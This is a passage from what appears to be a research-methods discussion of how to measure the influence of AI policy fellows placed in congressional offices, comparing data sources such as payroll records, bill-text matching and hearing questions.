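| Staff directories | Low to moderate | Moves between offices, including to the Senate | Names vary, and different people share them |
| Reused bill text | Low to moderate | Which earlier bill or proposal a passage came from | Offices copy from lobbyists, think tanks and one another |
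| Hearing questions | Moderate | Whether a member asks more, or more technical, questions about frontier AI | Another aide or an outside group may have written them |
| Letters to agencies and companies | Moderate | Work that never becomes a bill | Offices publish only some of them, often jointly |
| Evidence cited in bills | Moderate | Whether a bill's content changed, even if the number of bills didn't | An office may cite research to defend a decision it has already made |

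Payroll records are the best place to start. The House has published them electronically every quarter since 2016, and a former fellow's first appearance usually means that she has moved to a government salary. Researchers can then trace her later career through commercial databases. The data appendix to *Lobbyists into Government* describes how one of them, LegiStorm, gives congressional staff, lobbyists and agency officials unique identification numbers, which reduces the confusion caused by different versions of a name. Searching for the 28 untraced fellows from Horizon's first two classes would take little work and could largely settle whether they stayed in government, although someone would first have to find the names of most of the second class.

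Software can also compare every AI bill with earlier bills and published proposals in a few hours. A match shows where the wording came from, but not who chose it. Kao and Ji note that staff sometimes receive complete bills from lobbyists, and a fellow who removes a bad clause from one leaves no text to match. The most informative result would be an unusual technical definition, with no earlier published source, that appears first in a host office's bill and later in a bill from the fellow's next employer.

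Hearing questions may be the best compromise for a small study. They are public, dated and much more common than bills, and six of Shorr's ten fellows had helped prepare hearings. A researcher could test whether a member's questions become more technically specific when a fellow arrives, and whether they stay that way after the fellow leaves. Members often depart from their prepared questions, and outside groups suggest many of those questions. The researcher should therefore compare each member with others at the same hearing, who heard the same witnesses and probably received some of the same suggestions.
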